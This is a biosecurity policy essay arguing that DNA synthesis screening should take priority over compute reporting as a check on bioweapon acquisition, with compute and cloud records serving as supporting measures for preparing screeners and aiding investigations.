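There is a strong case for putting DNA screening ahead of compute reporting as a way to stop non-experts from obtaining biological weapons. Someone who never rents computing power still has to obtain any synthetic DNA the plan requires, and a supplier can check the order without knowing which AI model the buyer used. Screening would also catch someone who used no AI.

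The value of screening depends on how many suppliers do it and how well. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those caught a given dangerous order, a company chosen at random would stop it 72% of the time. An attacker might not choose at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want it to be hard to tell which suppliers are lax. The federal list of approved suppliers will help honest buyers, but it may work against that goal because it is public.

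### The case for doing both

DNA screening doesn't help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, except perhaps for some toxins. It also can't stop an attacker who gets a pathogen from nature or a laboratory, or whose supplier doesn't screen. Other checks would still help in those cases, but a report on rented chips would rarely be the best one, because a chemical supplier or an AI company that can read a suspicious conversation would usually know more.

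Compute reports could instead help DNA suppliers prepare for new kinds of orders. If officials learned that a developer was training a powerful model for designing proteins, they could ask for early access and test whether its designs got past the screening services. NIST could then update its standards before the model became public. The reports would have to cover the model's subject and abilities as well as the size of the training run, so developers would be better placed than cloud providers to file them.

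Cloud records could also help investigators after a DNA supplier reports a suspicious order. Investigators would then have a name and specific facts to put before a judge, who could order a cloud provider or AI company to hand over that customer's records. For this to work, providers would need to keep verified records, but they would not need to send routine reports.
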